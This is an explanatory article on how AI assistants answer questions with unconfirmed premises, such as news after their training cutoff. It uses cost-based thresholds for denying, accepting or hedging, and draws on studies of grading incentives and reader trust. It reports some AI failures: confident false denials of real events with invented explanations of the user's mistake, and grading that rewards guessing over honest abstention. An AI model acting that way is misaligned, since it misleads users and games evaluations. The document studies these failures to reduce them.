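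Google and Perplexity are not known to publish the full prompts behind their consumer apps, but both advise developers who build on their models. Google's guide to prompting Gemini 3 suggests adding lines that state the model's knowledge cutoff and the current year. Those lines address the problem Karpathy had when the model denied that it was 2025. Perplexity's guide explains that the search part of its service doesn't read the developer's system prompt, so an instruction there to check surprising claims can affect how the model writes its answer but not what the service searches for. Neither guide explains how the company's own app handles a premise it can't confirm, or what led Perplexity to flag Wired's question as "likely fraud".

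### How grading can reward a confident denial

Developers write system prompts for models that have already learned habits in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models teaches them to guess. Most of the well-known tests they reviewed give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know. Developers want high scores on such tests, so they have a reason to train models that always answer.

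Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how sure they have to be and subtracting points for errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, the scoring would be:

**Correct answer: 1 point. "I don't know": 0 points. Wrong answer: −t ÷ (1 − t) points.**

With this penalty, guessing has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *t*. If the required confidence is 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 50 percent confidence, a model's expected score for guessing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9, or −4 points, so the response should be "I don't know." At 99 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.9 points, so the model should answer.

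In the minister example, a model whose memory can't cover the period should give the premise that she resigned about a 50 percent chance of being true. Under ordinary grading, "She didn't resign" has an expected score of 0.5, while "I can't tell" always scores zero. A nine-point penalty for wrong answers makes "I can't tell" clearly the better response. A model whose memory covers the period well can still deny the resignation, because it can justifiably put the chance that she didn't resign at about 99 percent.

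This explains why a model might sound too confident, but not why it would deny the event, since guessing that the minister did resign would have the same expected score. One inference, which Kalai and colleagues don't make, is that a model might learn to deny unfamiliar events if most of those in its training exercises were invented. That is plausible because developers can easily make up events to teach a model to catch false premises, while the real events they include are often already familiar to the model from earlier training. If 80 of 100 unfamiliar events in the exercises were invented, denying them all would score 80 points, accepting them all would score 20, and always saying "I can't tell" would score zero.

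The habit would then fail once the model was in use, since most people who ask about a recent event the model doesn't recognize have presumably heard about a real one. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on false premises about cancer, and it then rejected every true premise in the cancer test. Developers could counter this by adding real events from the months between the cutoff and the release to the model's later training, but they generally don't disclose whether they do.

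Training doesn't always push models to guess. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer most questions about events after its cutoff. GPT-5 said it didn't know nearly all such facts when Qian and colleagues offered that option. Developers can therefore counter the incentive to guess, but it is unknown whether that incentive contributed to ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

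### Developers' own honesty tests

Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher when only correct answers count, but the newer model scores far higher when each wrong answer loses a point, because it declined to answer about half the questions instead of guessing. The test doesn't show how either model handles a premise about recent news, since a model can decline to name the year of an obscure event and still flatly deny a recent capture that isn't in its training data.

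Another OpenAI test, reported with the release of GPT-5 in 2025, comes closer to testing whether models check premises. The company removed the images from questions that depended on them, so each question falsely assumed that the user had supplied one. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

This is a large improvement, but the figures cover only questions with a false premise, so they don't measure how often each model would wrongly deny that a picture was there.

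Developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a model before its release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 highlights gains in coding, computer use, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. Tests of those skills usually count an unfinished task or a missing answer as a failure, so better results are weak evidence that a model will stop or decline to answer when it should.

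For questions about the news, a system card would have to report how often the model rejects true premises and accepts false ones. Developers are well placed to measure both because they know what data they trained the model on and can test it with and without search.

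## How to word an answer when the premise is unconfirmed

If a user asks why a minister resigned, and the assistant estimates a 50 percent chance that she did, it can deny the resignation, accept it, or hedge by saying that it can't tell and suggesting where to check. The best choice depends on the probability that the premise is true and on how much harm each mistake would do.

### A cost for each error

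Suppose a wrong denial and a wrong acceptance each cost 10 and a correct answer costs nothing. Hedging costs 1 whether or not the premise is true, because the user has to look elsewhere. The assistant should then follow two rules:

**Deny if: chance that the premise is true × cost of a wrong denial < cost of hedging**

**Accept if: chance that the premise is false × cost of a wrong acceptance < cost of hedging**

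With these penalties, the assistant should deny a premise that is less than 10 percent likely to be true, accept one that is more than 90 percent likely, and hedge in between. If the resignation is 50 percent likely, denying or accepting it carries an average penalty of 5, while hedging carries a penalty of 1.

Chow published a rule of this form in 1970 for programs that sort items into classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes its threshold as how much worse it is to abstain than to be right, divided by how much worse it is to be wrong than to be right, which here is 1 ÷ 10. When one of the two errors is worse than the other, the rule needs two thresholds, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for them. The assistant only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is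 on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent scoring method for tests. If a test requires 90 percent confidence, "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a right one. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users. A developer could still set different penalties for a few broad subjects, such as health.

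Hedging is only worthwhile if it does little enough harm. If either error does 10 units of harm, a hedge that does 5 or more is never better than choosing the likelier side. A vague reply that leaves the user no wiser could do that much harm, so a hedge should include something useful.

Models may not follow such a rule accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B declined more questions when researchers told it to require more confidence before answering. However, it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the required level. Without an instructed level, Gemma usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39 percent. That threshold would make sense only if declining to answer were about 61 percent as bad as being wrong.

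### An alert, a death and a rumor

The thresholds move when the costs change. In these invented examples, hedging always costs 1.

| Question | Cost of a wrong denial | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Deny below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did the minister resign?" | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| "Why did the regulator recall my heart tablets?" | 200 | 50 | 0.5% | 98% |
| "How did the actor die?" | 10 | 40 | 10% | 97.5% |
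| "Why did the band change its logo?" | 4 | 4 | 25% | 75% |

A user who is wrongly told that there was no drug recall may keep taking contaminated tablets, so the assistant should deny a recall only if it is almost certain. Wrongly accepting a recall is also dangerous because the user may stop taking a medicine they need. In nearly every uncertain case, the assistant should therefore hedge, for example by advising the user to ask a pharmacist before taking or stopping the tablets.

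A false report of a death can distress people and spread quickly, whereas someone who wrongly hears that an actor is alive will probably learn the truth soon. So the assistant should require more evidence to accept a death than a resignation. A mistake about the band's logo would do little harm, so the assistant can take a position on weaker evidence. If each of the four premises had a 5 percent chance of being true, the assistant should deny all except the recall. At 20 percent, it should deny only the new logo.

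### Five replies without search

Imagine a user asks in October 2026, "Why did the health minister resign last week?" The assistant has no search tool, its training data ends in June 2026, and the chance that she resigned is 50 percent.

| Reply | Example | Is the assistant entitled to say it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "She hasn't resigned." | No, because it has no information about last week |
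| Denial that also explains the user's mistake | "She hasn't resigned. You may have seen a misleading headline." | No, because it also has no evidence of what the user saw |
| Bare "I don't know" | "I don't know." | Yes, but the meaning is unclear |
| Conditional answer | "If she has resigned, the dispute over hospital funding may be a reason." | Yes, if it knows about the dispute |
| Cutoff, background and where to check | "My information ends in June 2026, so I can't tell whether she has resigned since. She was minister then and faced criticism over hospital funding. The ministry's website or a national news site should have the latest." | Yes |

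An explanation, like the one ChatGPT gave when it denied Maduro's capture, may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 US participants rated headlines or trivia statements before and after seeing an AI verdict, and about half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason.

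Wrong verdicts that came with reasons increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong verdicts alone did. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not necessarily protected. But the researchers had selected the explanations for quality, and participants found explanations less credible when they did not logically support the verdict. ChatGPT's remark about sensational headlines had this weakness, since such headlines can exist even if the capture happened. The study therefore suggests that a denial with a good-sounding reason does more harm than a denial alone, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from an explanation of how the user got confused.

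"I don't know" is ambiguous when a question has an unconfirmed premise. In reply to "Why did she resign?", it normally means that the speaker doesn't know the reason, so the user may conclude that the assistant believes she resigned. The assistant can avoid this by saying "I don't know whether she resigned."

The conditional answer suits a user who has just watched the minister resign on television and wants some background, but readers can overlook the "if". It is also a poor choice when the premise is an accusation. If someone asks why the minister took bribes, a conditional answer would supply a motive for something that may never have happened.

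The reply that states the cutoff is the best of the five, but its wording needs care. The assistant can accurately say "She was minister in June," but saying "She is minister" would be another unsupported denial. "I have no record of a resignation" is true, but it can sound like evidence that she didn't resign unless the assistant also says when its information ends. Putting the cutoff first reduces that risk.

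Stating the probability would not help much. Kalai and colleagues warn that numerical confidence can sound unnatural, such as being "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. "There is a 50 percent chance that she resigned" would also make the assistant's rough estimate seem more precise than it is.

A year after the cutoff, the same question could raise the probability to about 93 percent, above the threshold for acceptance. The assistant could then call the resignation likely, but it still wouldn't know the reason and shouldn't invent one.

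### The same question with search

If the assistant can search, it should do so before choosing any of these replies. Suppose an article on a reliable news site raises the probability from 50 to about 95 percent. That is enough to accept the resignation, but the threshold for a death is 97.5 percent, so the assistant would need a second, independent report, which would raise the probability above 99 percent.

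Once the assistant has found a well-supported report that the minister has resigned, it would be wrong to say "I don't know", which withholds what it found, or "if she has resigned", which casts doubt on the report. Its training cutoff is also irrelevant. A good reply would be "She resigned on Tuesday over hospital funding, according to [news site]", with a link and the date of the report. If the assistant instead finds that she answered questions in parliament as minister this morning, it can say that she hasn't resigned and cite the report of that session.

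When a search finds no report of an event, the wording of the answer depends on how likely the search was to find one if the event had happened. A week after a minister's resignation, a good search might have a 98 percent chance of finding a report. Finding none would lower the probability that she resigned from 50 to about 2 percent, so the assistant could say, "I found no report of a resignation on the main news sites, so she appears to still be in office." Ten minutes after a resignation, the chance of finding a report might be only 20 percent. Finding none would then lower the probability only to about 44 percent, so the assistant should hedge.

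The threshold for a denial is 0.5 percent for the tablets, so even 2 percent is too high. The assistant should say that it found no recall notice and still recommend asking a pharmacist.

The assistant also needs to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. If the search tool returns an error, the probability stays at 50 percent, and saying "I found no reports" would be misleading. Saying it without having searched at all would be worse.

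### How wrong verdicts affect readers

Most of the evidence on how answers affect readers comes from fact-checking experiments, in which people judge a headline before or after seeing an AI's verdict. These experiments differ from a chat in which the user already believes the premise, but they show that people can change their beliefs when an AI wrongly denies a claim.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 US adults. The fact-checks came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had no web search. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed three of the true headlines, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

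DeVerna and colleagues compared the beliefs of 247 people who saw headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts and 241 who saw only the headlines. Those who saw the verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had called false. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT had identified most of the false ones. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in the true ones.

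That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and the finding that belief dropped is based on only four headlines. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar effect with GPT-5.1 and live web search. Across two experiments, 705 US adults rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, discussed the headlines with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

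| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong denial reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct confirmation increased it. The wrong denial also changed trust at least twice as much as a wrong acceptance did. This supports treating a wrong denial as a serious error, but a change in trust is not the same as harm, because acting on a false headline can do more damage than ignoring a true one.

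The chatbots in this study drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning outlets, but which kind they used made little difference to the results. So people changed their views even when the outlets' politics differed from their own.

Wrong denials may also reinforce people's existing tendency to doubt news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of many experiments in which people judged news, finds that they lean toward doubt, and more so when the headline comes with a picture.

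Users may not learn to discount an unreliable assistant on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, without feedback on who was right, participants resisted some of an assistant's false claims but later trusted it as much as other participants trusted a helpful assistant. The researchers suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own view but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

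### How readers take expressions of doubt

Small changes in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives these reliance rates for different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
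| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The rates in the study are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "certain" is much too large to be. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" about something it knows well can therefore lead people to ignore a good answer.

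In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 US adults AI answers in a doubtful, neutral or highly confident tone, with few or many supporting facts. The answers concerned either factual claims or opinions. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. In 19 percent of all cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. This happened more often when the answer sounded doubtful.

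The AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct, so persuading people raised their accuracy from 63 to 80 percent. The same style would also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the minister example, these results suggest the assistant should state the background and the cutoff plainly and express doubt only about the resignation. Writing "It might be that she was perhaps minister in June" would cast doubt on a fact the assistant knows.

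The two fact-checking studies found different effects from an inconclusive verdict. Among the headlines that received this verdict from ChatGPT in DeVerna and colleagues' test, belief in the two false ones rose by 9.12 percentage points, while belief in the true ones hardly changed. In He and colleagues' study, a verdict of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, but in true headlines only in the first.

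The wording could explain part of this. ChatGPT's unsure replies often began "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support for the headline. GPT-5.1 gave its "Unverifiable" verdict after searching the web, and a claim that a search fails to confirm does deserve less trust. Neither study varied only the wording of the hedge, so this remains a guess. The results are also imprecise, because DeVerna and colleagues had only two such false headlines and inconclusive verdicts were uncommon in the newer study.

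### Three objections to hedging

An assistant that always hedges is useless, but the rule calls for a hedge only when the premise's probability falls between the two thresholds. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions. The premise is 99 percent likely to be true in 900 of them, 50 percent likely in 50, and 1 percent likely in the other 50. If the penalty is 10 points for an error and 1 point for a hedge, always hedging would add up to 1,000 points. Always choosing the likelier side would add up to about 345. Following the rule would add up to about 145, because the assistant would hedge only on the 50 questions whose premise is 50 percent likely.

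An assistant that adds a cutoff warning to every answer makes the important warnings easier to miss. It should mention the cutoff when the event could have happened afterward and leave it out of answers about older events, such as the Second World War.

Another objection is that answering "I can't tell" makes a hoax sound more credible. DeVerna and colleagues found a 9-point rise in belief, which gives this some support. Their finding also shows that a fixed penalty for hedging is too simple, because a hedge can do more harm when the premise is false than when it is true.

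The two studies allow a rough estimate of when an assistant should deny a premise rather than hedge, assuming the only harm is that readers end up believing the wrong thing. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, a wrong denial lowered belief in a true headline by 12.75 points, and a hedge raised belief in a false one by 9.12 points. If we treat the smaller changes as zero, the assistant should deny when the chance that the premise is true is below about 42 percent (9.12 ÷ (9.12 + 12.75)). The same comparison gives about 47 percent for He and colleagues' first experiment and 14 percent for their second.

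These estimates are crude, because the headlines that received each verdict also differed in other ways. But they are all higher than the 10 percent in the original example, so the risk of helping a hoax is a reason to deny more readily. They are also below 50 percent, so even by this measure the assistant shouldn't deny the minister's resignation without searching.

To lend less credibility to a possible hoax, the assistant can also leave out vivid details, avoid opening with "It's possible that", and tell the user what kind of source would settle the matter. It might also point out signs of manipulation. In an experiment with 749 US adults, Guo and colleagues gave some participants the same advice and reminder about persuasion techniques that they gave to language models. On unfamiliar claims, this widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point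 scale, without lowering belief in true ones. The improvement across all claims was not statistically significant, and the participants had practiced on examples, so a single sentence from an assistant might have a much smaller effect.

Some premises should get a plain no, and the rule allows for that. If someone asks why the Moon split in two last month, and the chance that it did is one in 100,000, a denial has an expected loss of 0.0001, far below that of a hedge.

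It is hard to decide which premises an assistant can plainly deny without searching, since even Maduro's capture might have seemed absurd the day before it happened. A developer could limit such denials to premises that conflict with well-established science or with settled facts from before the training cutoff. Resignations, deaths, arrests and attacks happen regularly, so an assistant should rarely rule one out from memory alone.

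### When the user insists or supplies a source

A user who disagrees may just repeat the claim, paste the text of an article or send a link, and these deserve different weight. The table uses invented figures for how much more likely each response is if the minister has resigned than if the minister hasn't. The starting probability of a resignation is 50 percent if the assistant hasn't searched, or 2 percent if it searched a week after the supposed event and found nothing.

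| What the user does | How much likelier if she resigned | New probability, starting from 50% | New probability, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | 1.5 times | 60% | 3% |
| Pastes the text of an article | 5 times | 83% | 9% |
| Sends a link that opens on a reliable news site | 20 times | 95% | 29% |

If a user insists that the premise is true but offers no new evidence, the assistant should keep hedging if it was hedging, or keep a well-supported denial and repeat the evidence for it. Asking where the user heard the news is more useful than arguing, because the answer may lead to a source the assistant can check.

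The assistant should treat pasted text like a screenshot, neither accepting it as proof nor calling it fake without evidence. It can reply, "According to the article you pasted, she resigned over hospital funding. I can't confirm that from here." This answers the question without vouching for the article. If the user pastes a notice about the tablets, the assistant should suggest contacting a pharmacist promptly, even though the notice is unconfirmed.

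A link the assistant can open is stronger evidence, especially if the page is recent and on the publisher's own site. If the assistant initially put the probability of the resignation at 50 percent, the link is enough to accept it. If it started at 2 percent, the link raises the probability to 29 percent, so the assistant should withdraw its denial and search again in case the first search missed something.

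If the assistant denied the resignation without searching, it should correct that mistake even before the user provides a source. It could say, "I shouldn't have said that she hasn't resigned. My information ends in June, so I can't tell." The assistant can do this without agreeing that she resigned, and the user is then free to trust a news report that the assistant had wrongly contradicted.
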